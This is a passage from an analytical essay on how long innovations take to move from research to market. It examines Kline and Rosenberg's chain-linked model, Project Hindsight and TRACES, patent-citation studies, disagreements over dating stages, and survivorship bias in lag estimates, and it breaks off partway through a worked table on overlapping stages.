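The claim that innovations depend on earlier science in general is fairly safe, but it is much less useful for measuring lags. If an aircraft depends on the whole of mechanics and thermodynamics, its research stage began centuries ago and has no clear end. A forecaster needs a particular piece of research whose completion allowed development to start. Kline and Rosenberg say that such cases are the exception, and a defender of the linear model who claims only a general dependence on earlier science no longer disagrees with them.

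The life sciences are probably the best place to look for a sequence of stages with usable dates, and Balconi and colleagues list them among the keywords of their working paper. Kline and Rosenberg cite genetic engineering as an example of new science that made a radical innovation possible. A drug company also has good reason to test a molecule before building the factory, which may be why Rothwell saw less need for parallel work there.

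Even in science-based fields, innovation depended on more than science. In a chapter that Nintil quotes, the economists Giovanni Dosi and Richard Nelson give medicine as an example of a field where scientific principles "help a lot but are rarely enough". In semiconductors, engineers used solid-state physics to make circuits smaller, but they also relied on practical know-how that was hard to write down. Borsato and Llerena (2024) attribute the rise of biotechnology to changes in law, government policy, finance and links between universities and companies, which developed together with molecular biology. They consider a new way of organising companies the most important result.

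Biotechnology therefore supports a weak form of the order claim, since molecular biology had to reach a certain point before anyone could sell products that used it. But a forecaster who timed only the science and the laboratory development would miss the concurrent changes in law and finance, which could have delayed those products.

### A diagram without dates

Critics and defenders disagree less than their language suggests, because both accept the classification claim. Kline and Rosenberg's model relies on separate boxes for design, testing and production, with arrows between them, and the refined model relies on a distinction between science and its use. Kline and Rosenberg dropped the idea that each kind of activity belongs to one period, since research in their model can happen at any time.

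The dispute is about the order of the stages, and mostly about where research belongs. Kline and Rosenberg moved research out of first place and allowed engineers to return from later steps to earlier ones, but they still expected design to come before production and production before marketing. Balconi and colleagues can defend a version of the order claim if it concerns which stages depend on which. They would have a harder time defending the claim that research finishes before development starts, because the evidence from Prandtl, the carburettor and Nissan counts against it.

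Neither side says much about additivity, the assumption that the lengths of the stages add up to the total lag. Kline and Rosenberg's arguments undermine it indirectly, because someone who assigns each stage one length can't know how many times engineers will have to repeat it. Often the engineers don't know either, since solving one problem may reveal another. Rothwell's parallel development undermines additivity more directly, because the lengths of overlapping stages add up to more than the total lag, although he was interested in how companies could move faster and not in whether historians could divide up a lag.

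The chain-linked model also has no time axis. A forecaster using the linear model could treat a position further to the right as a later date, even if this wasn't strictly justified. In Kline and Rosenberg's diagram, the arrows stand for flows of information and cooperation. The same arrow from testing back to design could represent an afternoon's phone call or a three-year redesign. The critics removed a method of dating innovations without offering another. They wanted to help managers and policymakers understand innovation rather than forecast it, so this omission isn't a failure on their part.

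In *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation*, Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues (2014) asked whether the model was useful for describing how an innovation system evolves over the long term, and found no clear answer. They redrew it in a notation that businesses use to chart workflows, and gave each process a starting event and an ending event. Developing an innovation begins when someone expects a market opportunity and ends with a product launch. Research begins with a question and ends with "true knowledge", and use begins with a felt need and ends when the user adopts the product.

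This is closer to what a forecaster needs. Some of the events, such as a launch, would be easy to date. But nobody records the day an answer became true knowledge, and a felt need may have existed for centuries before anyone could meet it. Micaëlli and colleagues also treat several of the links as conditional. An innovator may or may not work with researchers, inventors or public funders, so a forecaster can't tell at the start which processes to include in the total, let alone how long they will last.

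Diffusion got the least attention. The central chain ends with distribution and marketing, with no box for the years in which users adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Godin notes that the sequence from invention to diffusion has been as widespread as the linear model but that scholars have hardly criticised it. Kline and Rosenberg did know that the spread of a technology can be the hard part. They wrote that shipping containers greatly reduced the cost of handling cargo and needed only simple changes to ships and docks, and that the main obstacle was resistance from the unions.

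## Does research come first when innovations are traced back?

Kline and Rosenberg argued mainly from examples, and critics can choose examples that suit them. In the 1960s, two American government agencies had already funded more systematic studies. Their researchers started from finished innovations, traced them back to the research and engineering behind them, and counted the steps. One agency's researchers found almost no basic research among the steps, while the other's found it at the origin of every innovation.

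### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and it started Project Hindsight to find out what it was getting for its research money. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a howitzer, naval mines and a night-vision scope. The department chose varied types of equipment and, where possible, systems with an older counterpart that did roughly the same job.

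Teams of scientists and engineers identified what was new in each system compared with its predecessor. They asked the system's engineers where each new idea had come from, interviewed that source, and continued until they reached the person who had started it. They counted "events," each a short period of work in which someone had a new idea and first tested whether it was feasible. They considered only work done after 1945. Each team had about three months, and together they documented 710 events, probably between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

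Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, published its main results in the journal Science in 1967. They classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science was aimed at a practical need. Undirected research, which nobody had commissioned to solve a particular problem, made up only 0.3% of the events, or about two.

In most cases, the need came before the new idea. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. This order reverses the National Science Foundation's 1952 sequence.

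The dates of the events are also hard to reconcile with the claim that research comes first. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development had started. For Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, officials had approved development only after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that these assurances were wrong. Designers had judged what was possible by extrapolating from experience, and when they proved too optimistic, people had to do more research. Because the events include engineering ideas as well as research, they don't show that basic science came late, but they do show that people were still producing essential new knowledge after development had started, which a strict linear model rules out.

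The pattern was different for two naval mines, the Mark 56 and Mark 57. Their events were spread more evenly over time, and production started only after engineers had demonstrated a prototype. The amount of research done after development begins may therefore depend partly on how an organisation manages its projects.

### TRACES and the length of the look-back

The National Science Foundation sponsored a study that looked much further back, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). The researchers identified the key pieces of research and development, or "events", that led to each innovation, going back as far as the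 1850s, and sorted them by purpose. About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, done for knowledge without a practical goal, about 20% were research with a practical mission, and about 10% were development and application.

Ferrites, a group of magnetic ceramic compounds, show how long such a history can be. The researchers began with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and followed developments in magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, sometimes many years apart. The number of events peaked in the 1930s, and the history ended in the early 1950s with the first commercial use of ferrites, in computer memories. A researcher who looked only at work done after 1945 would have missed most of this history.

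The Hindsight teams had set themselves that limit. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. But engineers began developing the Hound Dog missile in 1956 and had essentially finished by 1959, so the teams could look back 14 years at most. Research that took 20 years to become useful could not have appeared in their history of the missile.

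TRACES can be used to estimate how much this matters. Twenty years before the innovation, about 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Ten years before, the figures were 85% and 62%. The table starts with 100 typical TRACES events and removes those a shorter look-back would have missed, assuming all the development events fell within the ten years before the innovation.

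| Look-back | Nonmission research | Mission-oriented research | Development | Nonmission share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 12 | 10 | 48% |
| Last 10 years | 11 | 8 | 10 | 37% |

A shorter look-back therefore cuts the share of basic research by up to about half, which is far too little to explain the difference between 70% and 0.3%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of innovations. The Hindsight teams studied new versions of existing kinds of equipment and counted only what the older version lacked. This excluded anything both versions shared, including Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which the engineers had learned at university. The first Polaris missile used surprisingly little new technology, and its launch tube relied chiefly on torpedo technology from before 1945. The TRACES researchers, by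 contrast, studied new kinds of product and counted their whole scientific background. Two of the five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, were tools for scientists, so we would expect scientists to have done much of the earlier work.

Each agency also found that the kind of work it funded was important. The Defense Department had financed more than 85% of the Hindsight events, and the National Science Foundation's study found basic research everywhere. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis by the Defense Department. The Foundation did have a motive, but the objection that Hindsight did not look back far enough is sound, and the lags in Hindsight's own report support it. That report also warns against using its results to judge the value of basic science. It says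 people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor.

Working backwards has a more serious weakness as a test of whether research comes first. It misses any research done after the innovation, such as the explanation of how aspirin works, and if taken back far enough it will reach some basic science behind almost any modern product. The finding that nonmission research provided the origins of all five innovations is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, notes that researchers prefer to work backwards because hardly anyone keeps the records needed to follow research forwards, and because sponsors have little interest in research that went nowhere. Because these studies start from innovations, they can't show how often research leads to one.

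### The Battelle follow-up

Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted no more than a minor improvement to a component. The Battelle-Columbus Laboratories tried to address this in a follow-up to TRACES, completed in 1973 and again funded by the National Science Foundation. The researchers examined ten innovations and separated "significant" events, which were important in an innovation's history, from "decisive" ones, which gave it a major and essential push.

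They emphasized the circumstances more than the type of research. According to Kostoff, the factors they considered important included early recognition of a need, available money and a technical entrepreneur who pushed the idea forward. Some innovations also depended on separate technologies coming together by accident. In all ten cases, invention continued during development, because people had to make further inventions before they had a product that customers would accept.

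Kostoff instead took the histories to show that many people could have acted as the entrepreneur once the necessary knowledge existed in several fields, and that the real constraint was how fast this knowledge accumulated. If so, an innovation has to wait for a pool of knowledge rather than for any single research project. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), written for the US Congress, similarly argues that innovations have depended on research that was decades old and often from seemingly unrelated fields.

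The three studies together cover only 35 cases, and some innovations may be counted more than once. Kostoff considered the selection too arbitrary to support general conclusions.

### Millions of patents

Patents offer a much larger sample. A patent cites earlier patents and sometimes scientific papers, so researchers can use these citations to look for links between inventions and science. In *The dual frontier* (2017), the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this for 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. They used the citations to connect the patents and papers in a single network, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of their business school.

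They then measured the shortest path from each patent to a paper. A patent that cites a paper directly is one step away. If it cites no papers but cites another patent that does, it is two steps away. They found that 61% of patents connect to an earlier paper by some path, and that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent. Most of the connected patents and papers were two to four steps from the nearest document of the other kind, so the typical link was indirect. Distances varied considerably by field, and mathematics papers tended to be especially far from any patent.

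These results rule out the idea that patented technology and science mostly develop separately, but 39% of patents have no path to a paper.

In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso use a newer method that doesn't depend on citations. They searched the full text of 7.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2023 for technical phrases, such as "monoclonal antibody," that had first appeared in a scientific paper. Only 22% of the patents cited a paper directly, but 96% contained at least one such phrase. The share of American patents connected to science is therefore 22%, 61% or 96%, depending on the measure.

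The highest figure is the weakest evidence about whether research came first. Two of the phrases most often carried over from papers into patents are "liquid crystal display" and "field-programmable gate array." Both name devices, and because engineers also publish papers, such a phrase can appear in a paper first even if engineering work produced the device.

The typical delay depends just as much on the measure. The average paper cited in a patent was 10 years old when the inventors filed the patent, but the average scientific phrase was 46 years old. Arts and Melluso found that inventors are more likely to cite the source of a recent idea. A forecaster who estimated the lag from citations would mostly measure the age of the latest research an invention drew on, and would miss the older ideas it built on.

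Patent researchers can also repeat Hindsight's mistake of looking back too few years. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege 2019) used papers from 1980 onwards and patents first filed from 1985 onwards, so a patent filed in 1985 could be linked only to papers from about the previous five years. If the only paper it cited was ten years old, the patent would seem to have no link to science.

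### What a citation can show

Patent citations serve a legal purpose by helping to establish what is new about an invention and so what the patent protects. Inventors have no duty to list every idea that helped them. Arts and Melluso collect several surveys that show how far a patent's citations can differ from the research its inventor used. Between 30% and 65% of patents whose inventors said they had relied on scientific research cited no papers. Inventors also considered roughly 50% to 70% of the papers cited in their patents unimportant to the invention.

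Errors of the second kind compound along a chain of citations. In a survey of about 380 American inventors, roughly half of the citations from one patent to another reflected no real influence. A patent three steps from a paper is connected to it by two links between patents and one from a patent to the paper. If half of the patent links and 40% of the paper links are genuine, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is genuine about one time in ten (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). The share of such patents that owe something to science may be higher, because a patent may have many chains and may also use science it doesn't cite. But the low probability for any one chain is a good reason not to treat a path through the network as a history of the invention.

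A genuine citation still shows only that the inventors used a paper. Showing that the research caused the invention, or that the invention had to wait for it, requires knowing what the inventors would have done without the research. They might have found the same answer by trial and error a year later, or they might never have found it.

Citations from patents to papers also favour the claim that research comes first, because inventors normally cite work that already exists. Finding cases in which technology came first requires looking at citations from papers to patents as well.

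Of the phrases in Arts and Melluso's study that appeared in both papers and patents, 57% appeared in a paper first and 43% in a patent first. The term "interleukin-7", which names a protein of the immune system, first appeared in a 1988 patent application by the biotechnology company Immunex, and 997 scientific papers later used it. A company's patent can therefore come before the scientific literature even in biotechnology, probably the most science-based industry.

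The split between 57% and 43% is approximate. Arts and Melluso dated patents from filing but papers from publication, which may be many months after the scientists finished the work, and this favours patents. But their papers go back to 1901 and their patents only to 1976, so a term from a 1950 patent would count as scientific if a paper used it before 1976. The first appearance of a phrase is also weak evidence of whether the work behind it was research or development. Still, the result fits poorly with a rule that new ideas always move from science to technology.

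Science may matter more for the valuable inventions that interest forecasters than for the average patent. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) compared the value of patents at different distances from science, using Ahmadpoor and Jones's measure. Arts and Melluso found that patents that draw more on scientific ideas tend to be worth more to their owners, even among patents that cite no papers. Companies that can afford good scientists may have other advantages too, so the science may not be what makes these patents valuable.

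### Why the order differs between fields

Research usually comes first when people can't notice or use a phenomenon until scientists have found it. Works in Progress gives the example of the electric generator, which depends on Faraday's discovery in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current in a nearby wire. Companies didn't deploy generators widely until decades later. The economist Richard Nelson doubted that people seeking better long-distance communication in the mid-nineteenth century would have come up with Maxwell's equations and radio. They would have had no reason to look there. Much of molecular biology is similar, since nobody could try to manufacture a protein before someone had discovered it. A company discovered interleukin-7, and the patent came before the papers, but the research still came before the product.

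Practice can come before research when people can see whether something works and can try again without knowing why it works or fails. Builders of steam engines could tell whether an engine pumped more water than the last one. They were making engines in the eighteenth century, and physicists developed thermodynamics in the nineteenth, partly to explain them. The bicycle is another example. In *Technological Innovation*, a review that drew on some 4,000 publications, Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues (1975) suggest that if innovations derive from scientific discoveries at all, they do so only in relatively modern times, and that even then the relationship is too complicated for simple cause and effect.

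The order can also change within one field. Edward Jenner introduced the first vaccine, against smallpox, in 1796, without any theory of germs. Nobody made a vaccine for another disease for almost ninety years, until scientists understood that microbes cause disease. Similarly, sanitation reformers had limited success judging water by its look, smell and taste, and water companies began to add chlorine only after the germ theory was developed. In both cases practice produced the first success and research came before most of the later ones, so a forecaster's conclusion about whether science leads or follows technology would depend on which products they looked at.

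Chemistry and electronics have more often followed the order the linear model predicts, at least for new kinds of product. The inventor of Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, started from compounds that earlier researchers had studied. But Hindsight suggests that engineers working on the next version of an existing product usually begin with a known problem and do research when they get stuck.

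Sometimes research comes both before and after the first attempts at an invention. At Bell Labs, the researchers who invented the transistor repeatedly revised their theory of semiconductors to explain unexpected experimental results. Each revision helped them build the next device, from failed prototypes to the first working transistor and then the improved design that became standard. Some research clearly came first, since Bell Labs would have had no reason to set up a semiconductor group before physicists identified semiconductors as a material. But the researchers later worked out much of the theory they needed in response to devices that didn't work.

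## Can each stage be given a beginning and an end?

Even where research does come first, a forecaster needs to know when it started and stopped to use its length. For the incandescent lamp, the length depends heavily on the starting date. Holland, whose research cycle ran from discovery to mass production, gave three dates for the lamp's early history, which Godin reproduces: Davy in 1800, Starr in 1841, and Edison and Swan in 1878. The lag to Edison is 78 years counting from Davy and 37 counting from Starr. Humphry Davy was a chemist studying the effects of electric currents, while John Starr was trying to make a lamp. A historian of science would probably start with Davy, and a historian of invention with Starr.

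Holland's dates don't establish when development took place either. He dated it from 1902 onward, at least 24 years after Edison and Swan. A historian who stops at Edison therefore leaves out development. Including it requires a date when manufacturers stopped improving the lamp, and Holland gave none.

### What researchers have measured

Enos avoided some of this trouble by measuring a single interval, from an invention to its first commercial use or sale. In his sample of 35 products and processes, the mean interval was 13.6 years, but the median was only eight. Mechanical inventions seemed to reach the market fastest and electronic ones slowest. The interval also seemed shorter when inventors tried to commercialise their own inventions.

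Measuring even one interval takes two dates, and Enos's closer study of oil refining shows how uncertain the earlier date can be. He covered nine processes for cracking, which splits the large molecules of heavy oil to make gasoline. For two of them, Burton and Dubbs, he named two inventions each. The mean lag for the nine processes is 12.1 years counting from the earlier inventions and 8.7 years counting from the later ones.

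Some of Enos's other starting dates are debatable too. For the Tube and Tank process, he counted 13 years from 1909, when the independent inventor Carleton Ellis applied for patents on continuous cracking, to 1922. But Standard Oil of New Jersey bought those patents to protect a process that was already well advanced. For fluid catalytic cracking, which uses a bed of powdered catalyst that behaves like a fluid, Enos again counted 13 years, from a patent application in 1929 to the first plant in 1942. That application concerned powder beds in general. The inventor extended it to cracking in 1936, and the oil companies did most of the development between 1938 and 1942. Counting from 1936 would give a lag of six years, and counting from 1938 would give four.

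Frank Lynn, who studied 20 major innovations for a US government commission in 1966, divided the lag into two stages. The incubation period began with the basic discovery and proof of technical feasibility, and ended when someone recognised a commercial use and committed money to it. Commercial development followed, and ended when the product or process went on the market. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a review of plans for solar power satellites, gives the averages as 19 years for incubation and seven for development.

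PRC described incubation as a time when "little or nothing of a concrete nature occurs", because other things the technology needs are still missing, so nearly three quarters of Lynn's average lag was mostly waiting. The wait also varied much more than development did. Incubation averaged 30 years in the early twentieth century, 16 between 1920 and 1944, and nine after that, while development averaged seven, eight and five. Each average covers only a handful of cases, but if the fall was real, a forecaster in the 1960s who relied on the overall average wait of 19 years would have expected about twice the wait that had become usual.

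PRC itself used past lags to make a forecast. Project Hindsight had found that work on a new weapon system started, on average, 13 years after work on its predecessor. PRC estimated that the power satellite and the innovations leading up to it would take two such generations, or 26 years, and so put the start of the satellite's development at the beginning of the 21st century. But Hindsight's average was for equipment that a defence department wanted and paid for, whereas no government or company had committed to building the satellite by that date.

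### Stages that add up by definition

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) made the most careful of these attempts to time stages. They followed 13 technologies, including solar panels, nuclear power, cars, mobile phones and cash machines. The first stage ran from invention, generally the first laboratory test of a prototype, until the product went on sale or, for electricity generation, until the first commercial units supplied the grid. The second ended at "widespread commercialisation", which they defined as the year when the number in use, or the installed capacity, first reached 20% of its peak.

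The total ran from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car, with a median of 32. The median for each of the two stages was 18 years. These add up to 36, four years more than the median total, even though each technology's two stages add up exactly to its total. Medians don't have to add up, because the technology in the middle of the list for one stage may be near the end for the other. The mean total, which does equal the sum of the stage means, is about 36 years.

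The stages add up for each technology only because Gross and colleagues ended the first stage and began the second on the same date. They warn that research and development rarely stops when a product reaches the market. UKERC, the British energy research centre that supported their work, notes in a longer review that technologies may spread at any stage. The 18 years before market introduction are therefore the time until the first sale, and a poor measure of how long research and development lasted.

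Solar power shows how much the choice of market can change the length of a stage. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and used a panel of these cells to power telephone lines in Georgia a year later. Gross and colleagues measured grid-connected solar power in Germany, which began commercially in 1991, so their first stage lasts 37 years. If they had counted any practical use, it would last one year. Starting the stage in the late 1870s, when scientists established the underlying effect, would add about 75 years.

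The car's 69-year lag surprised Gross and colleagues, given how quickly Americans took to driving. The lag ends in 1954, when the United States first reached 20% of the peak in their data, 258 million household vehicles in 2014. But a researcher applying the same rule in 1954 would have used that year's 53 million vehicles as the peak. Twenty percent of that is under 11 million, a level the country passed in the 1920s, so the lag would have been roughly three decades shorter. Under this definition, the end date keeps moving later as long as the market grows.

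Other researchers choose different endpoints. According to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020), the International Energy Agency estimated the time from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the first country to reach that share. The table lists its range with the other results.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, 35 products and processes | Earliest conception in roughly commercial form | First commercial use or sale | Median 8, mean 13.6 |
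| Lynn, 20 innovations | Basic discovery and proof of feasibility | Introduction as a commercial product or process | Mean 26 |
| Gross and colleagues, 13 technologies | First laboratory test of a prototype | 20% of the technology's own peak | Median 32, range 20 to 69 |
| International Energy Agency, reported by Axios | First prototype | 1% of the first country's market | 18 to over 100 |

These results can't show that energy technologies are slower than others, because the lags are measured between different events. Gross and colleagues' comparison within their own sample is better evidence. The four electricity generation technologies in the sample took a median of 43 years, and the nine other products took a median of 27. Gross and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because power stations last for decades and so take longer to replace.

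People also tend to drop the definitions when they repeat a figure. In a later policy document, UKERC summarised the research as showing that energy technologies typically take "3 – 4 decades" to go from early research and development to significant commercial deployment. But Gross and colleagues started counting at a working prototype, which comes after early research, and their sample included products outside energy, such as video recorders and cash machines.

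### Different dates for the same product

Researchers disagree about dates even when they seem to be measuring the same thing. *How Is Science Done?*, an undated teaching text, lists the years in which various ideas were conceived and realised. Five of the products it lists also appear in Enos's sample.

| Product | Enos | *How Is Science Done?* |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 1922–1935 (13 years) | 1907–1939 (32 years) |
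| Self-winding watch | 1922–1928 (6 years) | 1923–1939 (16 years) |
| Zipper | 1891–1918 (27 years) | 1883–1913 (30 years) |
| Xerography | 1937–1950 (13 years) | 1935–1950 (15 years) |
| Nylon | 1928–1939 (11 years) | 1927–1939 (12 years) |

The teaching text is a weak source, and Enos's dates are more reliable. Still, the gap for radar is larger than Enos's whole lag, and the two lists give different dates for both its beginning and its end. The teaching text also dates the realisation of the videotape recorder to 1956, the same year Gross and colleagues give for the invention of the video cassette recorder, which they say reached the market in 1975.

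Separate datasets can also draw on the same case histories. Enos took 23 of his 35 cases from *The Sources of Invention*, by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Klein (1977) also used that book in *From Invention to Commercialization*, and reported that fewer than half of 20 major chemical innovations had taken less than ten years. Yet most of the chemical products in Enos's list, such as DDT and Plexiglas, took less than ten. Enos and Klein may have chosen different products, but Klein also recorded the year of commercial success, which can come well after the first sale.

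Dating errors of a few years matter most to someone looking for patterns over time. In the 1970s the German economist Gerhard Mensch dated the inventions and first uses of what he called basic innovations, and found that the first uses clustered around 1825, 1886 and 1935. He thought depressions caused the clustering, because companies turn to neglected inventions when their established products stop selling. John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete replied in 1981 that his sample and dates were too unreliable to support this. They thought the spread of related technologies mattered more for growth than the dates of first use. Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, reports Freeman's view that a period's growth may come from technologies introduced much earlier.

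The self-winding watch, though hardly a basic innovation, shows how easily a date can affect such an argument. Enos dates it to 1928, just before the Great Depression, while the teaching text dates it to 1939, at the end. With a few dozen innovations spread over a century, a handful of such changes could create or remove a cluster. Economists were still arguing about the evidence in 1987, when Kleinknecht's *Are There Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* compared several long-run samples in response to a critic.

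### Improvement after the first sale

Even if everyone agreed on the date of the first sale, it would be a poor date for the end of development, because engineers keep improving a product after people start to buy it.

Enos measured how much this later work contributed in oil refining. His alpha phase runs from an invention to the first commercial plant. His beta phase covers improvements after that, which came from building larger units, borrowing advances from other industries and learning to run the equipment better. Kline and Rosenberg report his finding that, for four major processes, costs fell by an average of 4.5% a year in the beta phase, compared with 1.5% a year from the introduction of the new processes.

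In 1913 refiners using the Burton process, the first of the cracking processes, needed 56 hours of labour to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport. By 1922 they needed 9.1 hours and about 38% less raw material. The Tube and Tank process then replaced it, but initially required 12.3 hours of labour, more than the improved Burton process. By 1938 engineers had cut this to 4.4 hours.

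*Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* describes fluid catalytic cracking as no more profitable than existing processes when refiners first saw it in 1942. Its great potential emerged only over the next fifty years, through a long series of improvements.

Enos ended the beta phase when the next process came into use, since each new process tended to replace the old one at once. By this rule, improvement lasted nine years for the Burton process, 16 for Tube and Tank, and only four for the Houdry process, the first to use a catalyst. But these figures measure how soon a rival appeared, so they don't show that engineers had run out of ways to improve the older process. Nobody could have known the figures in advance without predicting when the rival would appear.

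In electricity generation, it is hard to find any event that could mark the end of a stage. Kline and Rosenberg note that American power stations burned seven pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine tenths of a pound in the 1960s. Engineers achieved this through better alloys, boilers and turbines, without any sudden major change.

A forecaster who ends development at the first sale will leave out much of the work that makes a technology economically important. Ending it when improvement stops is no better, because development then overlaps with most of diffusion. It is more practical to choose a level of cost or performance, such as the labour needed per gallon of output, and end development when engineers reached it. This gives a definite date, but the date depends on the level chosen.

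### Waiting for the price to change

Some of the time between a discovery and its use has little to do with how long any stage takes. The clearest case is synthetic rubber, which cost too much to compete with natural rubber between the wars. Kline and Rosenberg wrote that it was an economically inferior technology and "deserved to be neglected".

The Second World War made natural rubber scarce, and governments needed rubber whatever it cost. Manufacturers learned to make synthetic rubber more cheaply as they produced more of it, and it kept a stable market in peacetime. By Kline and Rosenberg's account, slow progress in chemistry was not what delayed the product between the wars. With the same science, the lag might have been about ten years shorter if the wartime shortage had come ten years earlier, and much longer if the war had not come.

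A historian who divides the whole period into research and development has to assign those idle years to one or the other. Adding them to development makes synthetic rubber look technically difficult, and a forecaster who applied the resulting average to another material would unknowingly be making a prediction about commodity prices.

Combined-cycle gas power stations, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to generate more electricity, illustrate this problem in Gross and colleagues' sample. The technology was invented in 1949 and reached widespread commercialisation in Britain in 1995, 46 years later. A European restriction on burning natural gas for electricity lasted from 1975 to 1990, and Gross and colleagues treat those 15 years in two ways. Their list of dates puts British market introduction in 1990, which gives 41 years before market introduction and five from then to widespread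 commercialisation. Their summary of stage lengths counts the restriction as part of deployment, which gives about 26 years before deployment and 20 years of deployment.

The total is the same either way, but the second stage is four times as long in the summary as in the list. Only the five years after 1990 might measure how fast the technology could spread when the law allowed it, and those years coincided with the opening of Britain's electricity market to competition. A forecaster would do better to report the 15 years separately and ask whether a similar restriction is likely next time.

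### The 17 years of medical research

Even in medicine, where journals, regulators and hospitals record many dates, studies of lags don't always measure between the same two points. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. In 2011 Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant examined this figure in a review called *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, and found that several studies had arrived at 17 years but had measured different parts of the process. The studies' agreement was closer to a coincidence than to confirmation of the figure, since there is no reason to expect an interval that ends when a drug goes on sale to be as long as one that ends when doctors routinely follow a finding.

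One of the best-known sources of the figure is a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. They added up delays from separate studies: about a year and a half for a finding to be accepted, published and indexed, six to thirteen years for it to reach reviews and textbooks, and just over nine for it to reach practice. The familiar total uses six years for the middle step, and using thirteen would give about 24. Adding the steps also assumes that doctors wait for the textbook, although some will have read the original paper or heard about it from a colleague.

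Stephen Hanney and colleagues tried a different approach in *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015). They placed dated events on overlapping tracks for different kinds of research and for putting the results into practice, then tested the method on seven histories of treatments for heart disease and mental illness. A researcher using their chart can measure the time along each track and the delay before work on the next track begins. The chart can show, for example, that a treatment was already in use while trials continued.

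Their method keeps more of the history than a single sequence of stages, and it doesn't require one kind of work to finish before another starts. It also makes the results harder to quote, since one treatment may have several reasonable lags. Seven histories are too few to supply typical durations for medicine, let alone for other fields. Parallel tracks avoid forcing events into a sequence, but the researcher must still choose the first event, and their review found no agreement on which to use.

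### Studying only the successes

Nearly all published lags come from technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, partly because good data were easier to find for successful products. Enos chose his refining processes because they had been very successful. But according to Kline and Rosenberg, the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market, so most inventions have no lag of this kind.

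Suppose engineers build prototypes of ten technologies in the same year. Four go on sale after 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, and the other six never do. A historian who studies only the four successes will report a mean lag of 17.5 years. That is correct for the successes, but an investor who applies it to a new prototype will overlook the 60% chance that it never goes on sale.

The measured lag also depends on when the study is done. A historian who looked at the same ten technologies 16 years after the prototypes would find only the two fastest successes and report a mean of 12.5 years. The slower ones would still look like failures. Recent technologies can therefore seem to move faster than old ones even when the pace has not changed. Gross and colleagues found that newer products had generally spread more quickly, but cautioned that the sample was small and that many of the newer products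 had not yet reached their peak.

An average lag can include unfinished cases, such as LED lighting. Gross and colleagues give LED lighting a lag of 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, but state that it had not yet met their definition of widespread commercialisation. In 2016 LEDs were only 0.6% of the light bulbs in British homes. The 24 years run only to the end of the data, so the true lag is longer.

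A study of successes done in 1935 would have left out synthetic rubber. One done in 1950 would have included it, with one of the longer lags in the sample. To avoid this problem, a forecaster needs to start with a list of prototypes from some past year and follow all of them, rather than collect more successes, and report how many were still pending or had been abandoned when the study ended.

### What a lag figure has to state

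A lag figure is usable if another researcher could get the same number from the records. Whoever reports the figure therefore has to name the two events it runs between, such as a laboratory test and a first sale, and say where they happened. "Research" and "commercialisation" are too vague. An average should come with the rule for choosing cases, the type of average, and the number of failures and unfinished cases. If the figure covers only one stage, the researcher should also say whether work of the same kind continued afterwards, and which stage includes any years spent waiting for a price or a law to change.

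Solar power's entry in Gross and colleagues' data can meet most of these requirements. Solar power took 55 years to go from Bell Laboratories' silicon cell in 1954 to 2009, when Germany's grid-connected solar capacity first reached 20% of its highest recorded level. The first 37 of those years came before the first commercial supply to the German grid, and research continued afterwards. This is one successful technology in one country, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that the next one will succeed. This description of the lag is clumsier than "three to four decades", but a forecaster who uses it will know which event the forecast is about.

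## What happens to total time when stages overlap or repeat?

A forecaster who has well-defined stages and a reliable length for each still has to allow for overlaps and repeats. The arithmetic for both is simple, and it also shows when speeding up one stage shortens the whole process.

### Subtracting the overlaps

Suppose a technology needs eight years of research, six of development, four to set up production and twelve of diffusion. These stages take 30 years if they run one after another. Now suppose development starts three years before research ends, production set-up starts two years before development ends, and diffusion starts two years before production set-up ends.

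| Stage | Length in years | Starts in year | Ends in year | Overlap with the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Development | 6 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
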